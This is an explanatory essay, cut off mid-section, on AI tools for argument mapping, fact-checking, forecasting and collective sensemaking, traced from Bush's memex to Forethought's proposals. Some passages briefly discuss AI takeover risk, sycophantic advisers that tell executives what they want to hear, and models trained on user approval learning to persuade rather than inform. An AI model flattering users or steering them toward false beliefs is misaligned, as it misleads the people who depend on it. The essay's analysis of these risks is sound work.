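# AI Tools for Better Public Reasoning and Collective Sensemaking

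## What AI reasoning tools are and where the idea came from

AI reasoning tools are programs that help people work out what is true and what to do about it. Most current ones run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Different tools map arguments, summarise research papers, check claims against sources, estimate the probability of future events, or talk a user through a decision. People have been building machines and procedures for these jobs since the 1940s, and most of today's ideas are much older than language models.

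Many town councils have had to vote on whether to keep adding fluoride to drinking water, and this dispute illustrates the jobs. Before voting, a council needs the arguments laid out. Supporters say that fluoride protects teeth, including those of children who seldom see a dentist. Opponents say that it may harm children's developing brains, that most people now get fluoride from toothpaste anyway, and that a town shouldn't dose its residents without their consent. Someone then has to gather the research, which runs from the 1940s to the present and spans dentistry, epidemiology and toxicology. Someone also has to judge it. Many of the dental studies predate the widespread use of fluoride toothpaste, so the benefit they found may be larger than the benefit today.

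Claims need checking as well. Suppose a leaflet tells residents that a US government review linked fluoride to lower IQ, but leaves out the dose. The National Toxicology Program did conclude in 2024, with moderate confidence, that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. But US health authorities recommend 0.7 milligrams per litre for tap water, and the review found too little data to say whether that level has any effect. The next step is to forecast how much tooth decay would rise within five years of stopping fluoridation. The final decision has to weigh the benefit to teeth against an uncertain harm and an objection about consent that no study can settle.

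People who work on these tools use the word *epistemics* for the ways a person or a society forms, checks and corrects beliefs. *Collective sensemaking* is the usual term for a group doing this together to work out what is happening and what it means. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) describes it as a cycle in which members interpret the evidence individually, tell each other what they think, negotiate, and reach a provisional understanding that is good enough to act on. The council, its staff, the residents at the public meeting and the documents they pass around are all part of that cycle.

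*Ground truth* is a reliable answer for scoring a tool's output. The leaflet's claim has one, because anyone can open the review and look for the dose. The forecast will have one in five years. The question of whether consent outweighs dental health has none, so a tool that helps with it is very hard to grade.

### How a language model answers

A language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It handles text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. During training, developers adjust the model's many internal numbers until its predictions match real writing, then train it further on answers that people or other models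 have rated. Many recent models also write out long working before they answer.

On its own, a model can draw only on what it learned in training. For recent or specialised questions, developers connect it to a search engine. The model writes a query, the software fetches documents and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with references for the sentences that draw on those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps a great deal, but in the basic procedure the model generates the references the same way it generates everything else, and nothing guarantees that a linked page supports the sentence that cites it.

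The same procedure also produces fluent falsehoods. Training rewards probable text, and a false sentence about fluoride with the right vocabulary can be nearly as probable as a true one. Both have equally polished grammar and tone, so fluency doesn't help readers spot the error, as it often does with people, who tend to stumble on subjects they don't know. Many tests and raters have also given more credit to a confident guess than to an admission of ignorance. Search reduces outright invention but leaves subtler errors. A model can summarise the toxicology review, omit the dose just as the leaflet did, and include a working link to the real document.

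### From the memex to Wikipedia

In *As We May Think* (1945), Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had coordinated the wartime work of some six thousand American scientists, complained that researchers were publishing far more than anyone could use. His example was Mendel, whose laws of genetics went unused for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to extend it. Bush blamed indexing, because a library files each item under one heading, while a mind jumps from one item to another by association.

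Bush's remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk that held its owner's books, papers and letters on microfilm and projected them on screens. The owner could bring up two items side by side and press a key to link them permanently. A string of links made a trail, which the owner could name, annotate, replay years later and copy for a friend. Bush's example was a man researching why the short Turkish bow had beaten the English longbow in the Crusades, going from an encyclopedia to a history to textbooks on elasticity.

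The memex was meant to help its owner gather research, but the owner still had to find each item, understand it and decide that it belonged with the last one. Bush expected a profession of "trail blazers" to grow up around this work. He thought machines could take over repetitive thought, including, some day, formal logic, but wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute."

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, moved from linking documents to linking the steps of an argument. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to increase a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems, and treated the person, the computer, the working methods and the training as one system to improve together. In a fictional part of the report, a character named Joe demonstrates a system that did not yet exist. Joe's computer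 stores an argument as a list of statements, and the user connects each statement to the earlier ones it rests on with "antecedent links". A reader who wonders "How come?" can follow the links back to the premises and accepted facts. Following them forward answers "So what?" by showing everything that depends on the statement. The computer can also draw the whole argument as a network of dots and lines.

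That is effectively an argument map, though it wasn't called one. Engelbart's machine did only the drawing by itself, while users chose the links and ranked the antecedents by importance. To work on a journal article, they first typed large parts of it into the computer, until the project got a machine that could read print. According to History of Information's *Douglas Engelbart Issues "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, the report led J. C. R. Licklider, at the US defence research agency, to fund Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center.

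Horst Rittel, a design theorist at Berkeley, came to argument maps from town planning. He wrote about "wicked problems", planning problems where the parties cannot even agree on what the problem is. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz proposed issue-based information systems, or IBIS, a notation with three main elements. An *issue* is a question, a *position* is a possible answer to it, and an *argument* supports or opposes a position. "Should the town keep fluoridating?" is an issue, "stop, and hand out free toothpaste" is a position, and the consent objection is an argument in its favour. IBIS began on paper, and in the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman, at a research consortium in Texas, built gIBIS, a program that displayed these elements as a graph that several people could edit. Someone still had to classify every remark and decide where it attached, which takes a skilled facilitator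 in a live meeting.

While Engelbart and Rittel were structuring arguments, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, developed the Delphi method for pooling judgements. Its purpose was to get the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts, as Dalkey and Helmer (1963) explained in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. In the first exercise, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 after several rounds of questionnaires, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

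In this procedure, experts answer separately and privately, so that nobody defers to whoever talks most. The organisers send back a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range of the middle half, and ask for revisions. Experts whose answers are far from the median have to give reasons, which the organisers circulate so that others can reply. The group's answer is the median of the final round, even if some experts disagree with it.

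Estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. On questions with a checkable answer, Dalkey (1967) reported in *Delphi* that opinions tended to converge and that the median moved toward the true value more often than not. On long-range questions, he could report only that opinions converged, and the same is true of the 167 to 360 bombs. In one of his experiments, 23 people answered twenty almanac-style questions with feedback between rounds, while a control group of 11 was only asked to think again. The control group's second answers were about as accurate, so much of the gain seems to have come from having a second look. In another, ten graduate students answered some questions by questionnaire and others in structured face-to-face discussion. Dalkey had expected discussion to do better, but the questionnaires were slightly more accurate. The median of the discussants' anonymous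 opening guesses would also have been more accurate than the consensus they reached. These are tiny samples of trivia questions, but the second result gave later forecasters a reason to collect estimates before a group starts talking.

People did nearly all the work in Delphi. Experts had to produce and defend their estimates over several rounds, and staff had to write the questions and condense the replies. Dalkey called the procedure "often rather cumbersome" and knew of no case where it had explicitly supported a specific policy decision. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

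Prediction markets took on the same task using money instead of questionnaires. Traders buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. When a contract that pays one dollar if a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, the price can be read as roughly a 60% chance of winning. The University of Iowa's market has offered contracts on US presidential elections since 1988, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, put its average error by election day at about 1.5 percentage points. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed such markets for disputed scientific questions, arguing that academic institutions reward popularity over being right. Bets would reward the scientists who were right, and the price would show everyone where opinion stood.

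A prediction market produces a number without the reasons behind it. Traders do all the research, each for private gain, and someone must write a contract precise enough to settle. Traders can't bet on "Will fluoridation turn out to be harmful?" until someone specifies a measurement and a date. Markets therefore work only for questions whose answers can eventually be verified.

Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, gathered and summarised knowledge on a scale that none of the earlier schemes approached. With links running between its articles, it also came closest to the "wholly new forms of encyclopedias" that Bush had predicted. The software stores every version of a page and lets almost anyone change it. Volunteers read the sources, write the text, argue over wording on discussion pages and remove vandalism, and some now also deal with machine-written submissions. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors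 settle disputes by checking whether a reliable published source supports a statement, so strangers can check each other's work without being experts in the subject.

### What language models made cheap

In almost all of these schemes, the bottleneck was that someone had to read a passage and say how it related to another. The memex owner did this for every link, Engelbart's users for every antecedent, the IBIS facilitator for every remark, the Delphi staff for every batch of replies, and the Wikipedia editor for every footnote. Computers could store and draw the results but could not do the reading, so it stayed on the human side of Bush's line.

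Language models expanded what reasoning tools could do. Among the first tools to use them this way were WebGPT, an OpenAI research system from 2021 that searched the web and answered questions with references, and Elicit, a research assistant from the non-profit Ought that found papers on a question and extracted what each had reported. The same kind of model can label a remark as an issue or an argument, propose links between statements, or condense fifty experts' reasons into a page, and it can do so when a person needs it. Koon (2025), in *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*, points out that courses in critical thinking bring moderate or inconsistent gains, that students take them years before they need the skills, and that most people never take one. A button in a news browser that checks the article on the screen for fallacies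 avoids that delay, though it may have other faults.

Using AI to check a single social media post now costs little. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of five tool proposals from a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, assumes that a model needs about 1,000 tokens to decide whether a post calls for a correcting note and to write one. With high-quality models, that comes to between one and ten cents a post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Marking up everything a person reads would cost much more. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence, an hour of reading uses 3 million tokens and costs at least a dollar, possibly hundreds. Forethought offers these as rough guesses and says the token count for a post could be off by a factor of ten either way. A human fact-checker could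 not annotate the same 600 sentences in an hour.

AI tools have sped up producing a synthesis more than checking it. A literature review used to mean sorting the papers, comparing their methods and revising the groupings as new evidence came in, and a person who had done all that could defend the conclusion. Guan and Rieh write that a ready-made synthesis reduces this work to judging whether the output looks plausible. A councillor who asks a tool about fluoride may get forty studies sorted into four groups. She can tell whether the page reads sensibly, but to find out which studies the search missed, or how much weight the old dental trials got, she has to open the papers, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her. The problem spreads in teams, where colleagues either re-check work they would once have trusted or accept it without the argument that sensemaking depends on.

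Designers disagree about what to do. Koon would keep AI "pre-conclusive", meaning that the tool supplies information, opposing views and ways to compare options, and the person draws the conclusion. Guan and Rieh would let AI agents add interpretations to a shared workspace, provided that the system records who or what contributed each one, keeps the evidence attached, and preserves competing interpretations until people choose between them. Neither proposal comes with a user test. Koon's approach also requires some of the effort that people use AI to avoid, which is a drawback if they can get a finished answer from an ordinary chatbot.

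The remaining problem is getting people to use the tools. Tools that built on Engelbart's and Rittel's work never reached a wide public, partly because entering an argument in structured form took work from the person typing and mostly benefited others. AI can now do much of that work by reading ordinary text. Even so, Forethought expects the social obstacles to be larger than the technical ones. It proposes, for example, a browser widget that would rate public figures on whether their past claims and predictions held up. The widget could probably be built today, but readers would have to care enough to install it and trust its ratings. The figures with the worst scores would have a strong incentive to call the ratings unreliable, and perhaps to launch rival tools.

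## Deciding whether to build these tools, and which first

Since readers may never install these tools, spending scarce time and money on them needs a justification. Most people who argue for building them are thinking of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the economically important work people now do. They expect it to bring many large decisions in a short time, such as how to control AI systems that don't do what their makers intended and whether to give AI systems rights. Leaders and voters will make those decisions with whatever reasoning habits they have by then.

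### The case for starting early

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, comes from "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want a takeover, but he thinks many of them underestimate the chance of one. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, he would more than halve his estimate of its probability. He reasons the same way about human extinction. Almost no powerful people want it, and he strongly suspects that the others could stop the few who do.

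The halving is one person's judgement, and it assumes that leaders who see a risk will act on it. Rival states might not, if each would rather run some risk of a takeover than let the other side win. Finnveden is fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop racing if everyone involved put the chance of a takeover at, say, 20% or more. Someone who expects them to race anyway will see much less value in informing them.

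Finnveden also argues against waiting for better AI to fix everyone's reasoning, because early choices may persist, though he calls this part of the case less solid. People with poor methods can't easily tell which new methods are better, so poor methods tend to survive. Before anyone knows what an AI method will conclude, all sides can also promise to take it seriously, since each expects it to confirm what they already believe. A council could now adopt an evidence tool for the fluoride vote with support from both camps. But once the tool reports that the dental benefit has shrunk, or that nobody has shown harm at the dose in tap water, one camp has a reason to call it broken.

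A 2026 Forethought essay on how AI could help or harm public understanding applies the same idea to whole societies. People with better information and tools can more easily see how to improve them further. The essay cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of good reasoning reinforcing itself. Its examples of bad reasoning doing the same are cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds more feedback loops. Text that models write becomes training data for later models, so errors can carry forward, and experience with early chatbots shapes what users expect and pay for.

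Such spirals have usually slowed down because distorting what a society believes takes many willing helpers, and because people gradually learn to see through new tricks. Forethought expects AI to weaken both limits, since machines can replace the helpers and the tricks may change faster than people learn. It thinks it is "decently likely" that societies will end up reasoning much better or much worse than they ever have. The essay doesn't measure how strong these feedback loops are, and a few selected cases can't show that. Nazi Germany, one of Forethought's examples of a propaganda state, did not last, but it took defeat in war to end it.

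Ozzie Gooen imagined a bleaker outcome in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025), which is labeled "speculative fiction". In his scenario, people use AI to defend their false beliefs indefinitely, and it's unclear whether AI systems that argue for better beliefs can persuade them.

Some people in AI safety hope for a more specific benefit. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise, a scenario usually called an intelligence explosion. If leaders in several companies and countries already rely on AI advisers with a good record in policy analysis, advisers that reason well should identify the acceleration as dangerous and warn against it. Leaders who distrust each other but trust the advice could then agree to slow down.

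Several things could keep AI advice from improving decisions about AI development. Developers have a commercial reason to train models out of raising worries about it. A model that has learned to please its users will tell an eager executive that the plan is sound. If rival camps use different advisers, the cautious camp may stop while the others continue. Good advice also has to come early enough. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check answers immediately, as in mathematics and coding, so a model may be able to speed up AI research well before it can give good advice on whether to do so.

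### Differential development

The usual answer to that timing problem is *differential development*, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. In biology, a government might pay for faster vaccine production while restricting work that makes viruses more transmissible. The two are harder to separate in AI, because the same model can do both protective and dangerous work.

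Finnveden distinguishes understanding, which covers forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from building, which covers coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that it is good to be further ahead in understanding, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and understanding helps people anticipate these problems.

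He gives four reasons to think someone could advance understanding separately from engineering. Engineers usually get quicker and clearer feedback than policy analysts, and can more often write down a precise mathematical model of their problem. Their work splits more easily into specialised parts, whereas a policy analyst has to combine messy evidence from many fields. Politics also distorts policy analysis more than it distorts engineering. All four reasons have exceptions, but where they hold, a method that helps an AI model weigh conflicting evidence on a trade deal may do little for its chip designs.

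We can make a similar comparison for persuasion, between how well an AI system persuades people of true things and how well it persuades them of anything. Developers can easily measure whether a chatbot changed a user's mind, but it is harder to measure whether the change was towards the truth. A developer who simply trains for persuasion will therefore get a system that is good at persuading people of both true and false things. Finnveden wants developers to give people more reason to doubt an AI system's unsupported claims, while letting them accept a claim that comes with an argument in small steps, some of which they have checked themselves. This is part of a wider project that researchers call *scalable oversight*, which means helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, often with other AI systems as assistants.

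AI models may already contain useful knowledge that nobody can access. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop many interesting hypotheses about the world while its developer sees only the projected prices. Work on extracting and verifying what models have learned therefore counts as differential development too. It also makes an AI takeover less likely, because it narrows the gap between what AI systems can do for their developers and what they could do for themselves.

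Making AI reason well about strategy or philosophy may require making it more capable at everything. Current training needs a lot of data or feedback, and those fields have little of either, so a breakthrough there might carry over to weapons design or AI research. The less risky options are to collect examples of good judgement in particular fields, or to build procedures around existing models, such as structured debate, that improve their answers without changing the models. It is unclear whether these options go far enough, and doubts about this are a reason to expect less from the whole approach.

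### Reasons not to bother

Stronger general models may make these tools obsolete. AI researchers use the term *bitter lesson* for the observation that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. A forecasting program that leads a model through fixed steps, such as finding how often similar events have happened and then adjusting, may do well for a year and then lose to a newer model without one. Finnveden accepts this, and expects many short-run improvements to stop mattering within a couple of years. He prefers projects that gain from more computing power, such as systems that generate large numbers of forecasting questions for later models to train on. He also sees some value in tools that won't last, because they can show a government or an AI company what is coming, and the people who built them keep their skills. These are good reasons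 to build some short-lived tools, but they give little support to a thin layer of software around someone else's chatbot.

Companies may also build good tools without any encouragement. The philosopher Dan Williams has argued that ordinary commercial chatbots already help. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling language models a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards expert opinion after social media had shifted it towards the masses. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) points to an article with some supporting evidence from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, but also to reports of "AI psychosis" that suggest the opposite.

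If Williams is right, the council's residents will get a decent summary of the fluoride evidence from whatever chatbot they have on their phones, so a special tool would add less. But a company has little reason to pay for independent checks on its own chatbot's honesty, and it might train a model on something like its own profits without noticing how that slants the answers. AI companies also may not put much effort into forecasting and strategic analysis when they could use the same systems for technical research. Finnveden can easily imagine them doing either. So the objection rules out building tools that companies will build better, but not doing work they have little reason to do.

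Better tools can also make bad actors stronger. A program that shows a council where its disagreement lies will also show a lobbyist which argument might sway the last undecided councillor. Forethought worries that a group with the best tools could turn its information advantage into money or political power, and use that to stay ahead. Its partial answer is that some tools favour defence over attack. A trail of sources is hard to fake, so software that traces claims to their origin hurts liars more than it helps them. Politicians will respond to software that highlights manipulative language by choosing subtler words, but Forethought thinks clearing away the crude manipulation would still be a large gain. Forecasting and strategic advice tools don't inherently favour defence. For those, Finnveden wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same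 time so that they can check one another.

The best-supported objection to building these tools is that people often decide badly for reasons that have little to do with missing information. Williams (2022), in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, argues that misinformation makes up a minimal share of the information most people consume, and that its heaviest consumers are mostly people who were already committed partisans. People want to believe things that flatter their group or protect their standing in it, but they also want to feel objective, so they need arguments for those beliefs. When many people want arguments for the same belief, pundits and media firms compete to supply them for money and status. Williams (2023) develops this into an economic theory in *The marketplace of rationalizations*. These arguments can mislead by selecting which facts to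 include, even when every detail is accurate, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the larger problem is people rejecting good information. People who refuse vaccines or think an election was stolen have all heard the correct version somewhere, he said. He doesn't expect language models to make things much worse, because people's attention limits propaganda and there is already far more text than anyone will read. He added that he knew little about the models.

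*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects experiments in which political messages had little effect on votes. Across 40 field experiments, the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on how Americans voted in general elections was zero. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. Fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible influence on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. The paper also cites combined data from 194,000 people in 40 countries suggesting that people spot false news well and are too sceptical of true news. Most of these experiments tested advertisements and news items, so they don't show what long conversations with a persuasive chatbot would do.

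All this makes it hard to believe that correcting the public's facts would by itself change many decisions, but it does less to weaken the argument about unforced errors. Williams himself writes that people are rational and vigilant when their goal is to be accurate, and Mercier says that people readily change their minds when they hear a good argument or talk with colleagues and friends. Nobody wants to die in a catastrophe, so a leader asking whether an AI system is safe should, in principle, want the true answer. But the head of an AI company also stands to lose a fortune and a reputation if the answer is "no". Finnveden thinks that people often choose the truth when someone puts the choice clearly enough, and that unclear evidence gives them an excuse to believe what suits them. A good tool would weaken that excuse. No study here has tested how much this changes the behaviour of people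 with a great deal to lose.

The findings on excessive scepticism also suggest a different target for the tools. If people mostly fail by rejecting true information, a tool that gives them sound reasons to trust a source could do more good than another one that detects lies. A commenter on Forethought's essay suggested that most of the task may be getting people to try to understand things accurately. The commenter wrote that people under threat look for safety in a group, and their beliefs then help keep them in it.

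Builders also have to decide whose reasoning to improve. Forethought distinguishes helping everyone reason better ("raising the floor") from helping those who already think most clearly ("raising the ceiling"), and doesn't say which matters more. Finnveden cares especially about AI companies and governments, because they will be making the decisions when advanced AI arrives. A minister can give a tool hours of attention and has trained staff to help, while a tool for voters has to work in seconds. Concentrating on a few leaders is cheaper and fits the argument about unforced errors. But it risks producing the well-informed clique that Forethought fears, so the leaders' critics need the same tools.

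### Four questions to ask of a tool

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes nineteen candidate technologies, from notes that correct misleading content to automated negotiation, and nobody could build them all at once. The objections above suggest most of the criteria for choosing among them. A builder can ask whether a tool will still be useful once models improve, whether the market would supply it anyway, whether there is ground truth to test it against, and who would adopt it.

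Builders can test whether a tool will stay useful by giving its task to the newest general model with a plain instruction. If the tool does only slightly better, or its lead shrank a lot with the last release, general models will probably catch up soon. Work limited by the pace of people tends to stay useful longer. Collecting examples of wise decisions takes years however good the models get, and so does recording how a research group argues its way to a conclusion.

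Finnveden would leave some work to companies because they already have huge incentives to do it, such as developing methods for training models on machine-written data and general-purpose agents that can work for long periods. He also sets aside useful but narrow tools, such as software that finds and combines medical trials, because perfecting one would barely speed up larger strategic work. A charity can still contribute in an area that companies dominate by publishing evaluations of existing tools, which costs less than building a rival and gives the companies a reason to improve.

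How good a tool can become depends on how well developers can check its answers. Coding systems are strong partly because developers can check whether a program works. Without such a check, developers have to rely on human raters or a stand-in measure, such as reported user satisfaction. Training hard on a stand-in raises the system's score, but beyond some point it may no longer improve the answers, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The warning sign is that ratings keep rising while results from expert spot checks don't improve.

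Builders are most prone to wishful thinking about adoption, so they should be able to name a specific user, such as a council clerk who has to write a briefing every month. "The public" is usually too broad. Human forecasting, for example, never became common in most professions. Finnveden guesses that its methods helped, but not enough for outsiders who used them to beat experienced professionals who didn't. He thinks AI forecasting will spread more easily, because people already measure AI with numbers and its advantages should eventually be large. He would test tools outside government before offering them to officials, and would start some projects inside AI companies, since outside groups may not be able to keep up.

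A poor answer doesn't always end a project. If the work won't last and a company will do it better anyway, the builder should usually stop, unless a quick demonstration would persuade someone important. If there is no ground truth, the builder should research how to grade the tool before building it. If nobody can name a user, the builder should find one before working on features.

### How the bottleneck moves

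Whether to build these tools, and which to build first, depends on what is scarce at the time. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), models weren't good enough for many of these tools two years earlier. Current models could run a number of them well, and the main shortage now is of people to do serious development work.

As AI takes over more of that development, anyone with enough computing power could have AI systems design, build, test and improve a tool. Skilled developers would then be much less of a constraint, but Forethought expects computing power, trust and ground truth to become scarce. Scarce computing power favours rich companies and governments. Trust matters because a fast-improving tool is no use if people ignore it or choose a worse one. Ground truth means known correct answers to test against. Automated developers can test a thousand versions of a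 forecasting tool against past events, but they can't tell which of a thousand essays on consent is most nearly right. Human raters could choose, but they would account for a growing share of the cost as everything else becomes cheaper.

If this is correct, a small group shouldn't spend its effort on code that a richer organisation will soon be able to produce in an afternoon. Forethought suggests persuading wealthy, public-spirited organisations to care about these tools now, gathering the data that later tools will need, and letting outsiders inspect how a tool works. The forecast depends on AI automating much of research and development, although Forethought says its basic points hold even if AI only makes human researchers much faster. If neither happens soon, ordinary software development will remain the bottleneck, and a group that delayed building will have lost time.

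### Forecasting, misinformation and conceptual research

Forethought works through three examples, and they come out very differently.

Forecasting has the best ground truth of the three, and a forecasting tool builds up a public track record. Forethought thinks that people are probably already willing to invest in these tools and that a good record will help with adoption. Another forecasting product is therefore a poor choice for a small charity, which would do better to work on the data behind all such products. The most useful contribution would be models trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers could ask a model with no text from 2015 or later about events in 2016 and see within minutes which ways of reasoning work. With an ordinary model, they can't tell whether it predicted an event or remembered it.

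Making such a model is awkward because someone has to date billions of documents, and web pages change after publication. An article from March may contain a correction from June that gives the answer away. One research team avoided this problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, but this cut its system off from most of the web. Finnveden points out that the dating needn't be perfect, because a filter that mistakes an old document for a new one only leaves the model with slightly less training data. Developers could also train some models on documents in the order they were written, but they would have to commit to that before an expensive training run, so he wants small trials early. Forecasts more than a year ahead remain difficult because they provide almost no results to learn from. He would use forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of argument tend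 to be right, then apply those lessons to longer forecasts.

Misinformation trackers can check some claims against ground truth, like the leaflet's missing dose, but have much less to check against for others, like a slanted selection of true facts. Forethought's main concern is that people will keep trusting an established tool whether or not it deserves it. Automation makes this more urgent. Building a good tracker now takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once compute is the main ingredient, a propagandist who can pay for it can build a convincing tracker too. Forethought therefore favours starting early and letting outsiders audit everything. It tells those who hesitate for fear of entrenching a flawed tool that some tool will become established anyway, and that if they stay out, someone else will build it.

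The evidence from Mercier and from Simon and Altay is a reason to choose the users carefully. The people most devoted to false stories are the least likely to install a tracker, and correcting facts seldom changes votes. Journalists, editors and council staff, whose reputations suffer when they repeat something false, look like better first users than the general public. A tracker for them can also be slower and more detailed, and include the evidence for each verdict.

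Conceptual research means working out what a question is really asking and which distinctions matter, as when philosophers ask what would make a machine conscious. Much of philosophy and strategy has no answer key, and Forethought thinks tools are most likely to mislead people unnoticed in this kind of work. An explanation can feel clarifying when it isn't, and people are bad at telling the difference in the moment. Training a model to give answers people find helpful could therefore teach it to persuade. The stakes could be very large, because people who are wrong about machine consciousness might hand power to AI systems that have no experiences, or mistreat systems that do.

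For this area, Forethought suggests looking for training methods that there is some reason to think will lead to the truth, such as *self-play*, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play works in chess because the rules determine who won. In a debate about consciousness, a judge has to decide, and if the judge is another AI system, its small errors may grow with each round of training. Someone would have to show that the errors shrink instead, and Forethought says it has no clear picture yet of what a solution looks like. It sees some risk that nobody would use a tool for conceptual research, and also a risk that people would adopt one before anyone had a good way to tell whether it helps.

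## Mapping arguments and finding what a disagreement turns on

An argument map is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack others. Language models can now draft one from ordinary text, whereas people had to add the links by hand in Engelbart's and Rittel's systems. People can check a map of the arguments about the consent question against what the participants wrote, even though nobody knows the correct answer.

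### From a letter to a map

Suppose a resident sends the council this letter: "The council should stop fluoridating our water. Every bathroom has fluoride toothpaste now, so the water adds almost nothing. And nobody asked us whether we wanted to be medicated."

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, break the job into a series of narrow prompts, because models tend to lose track of the overall structure when they do everything in one pass. The model first lists the claims, leaving out anything that isn't part of the argument, and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. The letter has four:

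1. The council should stop fluoridating the town's water.
2. Every household has fluoride toothpaste.
3. Fluoridated water now adds almost no protection for teeth.
4. The council never asked residents whether they wanted fluoride in their water.

The model then picks the main conclusion, claim 1. The software prompts the model to list which of the remaining claims support or attack claim 1, then repeats this for each claim the model returns, until none are left. Claims 3 and 4 support claim 1, and claim 2 supports claim 3. The software blocks links back to earlier claims, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

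The model also has to identify which premises work separately and which work together. Claims 3 and 4 are separate reasons, since the complaint about consent would still apply even if the water did protect teeth. Other premises only work jointly, and the letter leaves some of them out. The writer argues that the water adds almost nothing because there is toothpaste in every bathroom, which must assume that people use the toothpaste and that it protects teeth about as well as the water does. Claim 4 supports claim 1 only if a council needs residents' consent before adding fluoride. The model writes out these unstated premises, and the diagram shows them in a different colour from the writer's own claims.

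Suppose a dentist replies that many local children don't brush, even if they have toothpaste at home. The dentist accepts claim 2 but disputes that claim 3 follows from it. Philosophers call this an *undercut*. A *rebuttal* disputes a claim directly, for example by citing a survey that found many households have no fluoride toothpaste. The distinction matters because the council clerk would need figures on brushing to check the dentist's objection, but figures on toothpaste ownership to check the rebuttal.

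A council that receives two hundred letters also needs to merge duplicates, or the map will show the toothpaste claim eighty times. The hard part is deciding how alike two claims must be to count as duplicates. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tried three rules for grouping large numbers of machine-written questions in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* Under the strictest rule, two questions match if they address the same point of disagreement. Under the middle rule, they match if settling one would necessarily settle the other, and under the loosest, they match if settling either would end the same dispute.

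Suppose another resident complains that the town never held a vote on fluoride. A loose rule would merge this with claim 4. But a referendum would satisfy that resident and not someone who believes that no majority may medicate a neighbour. After the merge, the council would see one complaint with an easy remedy that many of the people who made it would reject.

### How much structure to draw

Most systems only mark whether one claim supports or attacks another. Readers grasp these links quickly, but a link doesn't show why one claim is supposed to support another.

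The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin offered a fuller layout in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), with the claim, the data behind it, a *warrant* (the rule that allows the step from data to claim), backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably", and the conditions under which the claim would fail. In the letter, the warrant is that people with toothpaste at home get enough fluoride from it. Anyone using Toulmin's layout has to write down that warrant, which is the part of the argument the dentist disputes. But people seldom state their warrants, so the mapper has to supply much of the content and has more chances to get it wrong.

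The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung took the opposite approach in 1995. His frameworks leave out what the arguments say and record only which ones attack which, so that a computer can work out which to accept. In the most cautious version, the computer accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. If nothing attacks the dentist's objection, it defeats the toothpaste argument. If somebody shows that a school programme gets those children brushing, the computer rejects the objection and accepts the toothpaste argument. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, both stay undecided.

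Dung's method is useful for long exchanges, where people forget which objections someone has already answered. But its basic form treats every attack as successful, so a weak objection defeats a good argument until someone answers it. Pirozelli and colleagues point out that such frameworks are poorly equipped to judge whether a premise is plausible. A support-and-attack map with undercuts would probably be enough for a council briefing, with Toulmin's boxes for the few arguments that could change the vote.

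### How well models do each step

Researchers call this work *argument mining*, and for years they did it with small models trained on hand-labelled text. IBM's Project Debater, the best-known system of that period, searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence. In 2019 it argued for preschool subsidies in a live debate with Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, and audience opinion shifted towards Natarajan's side.

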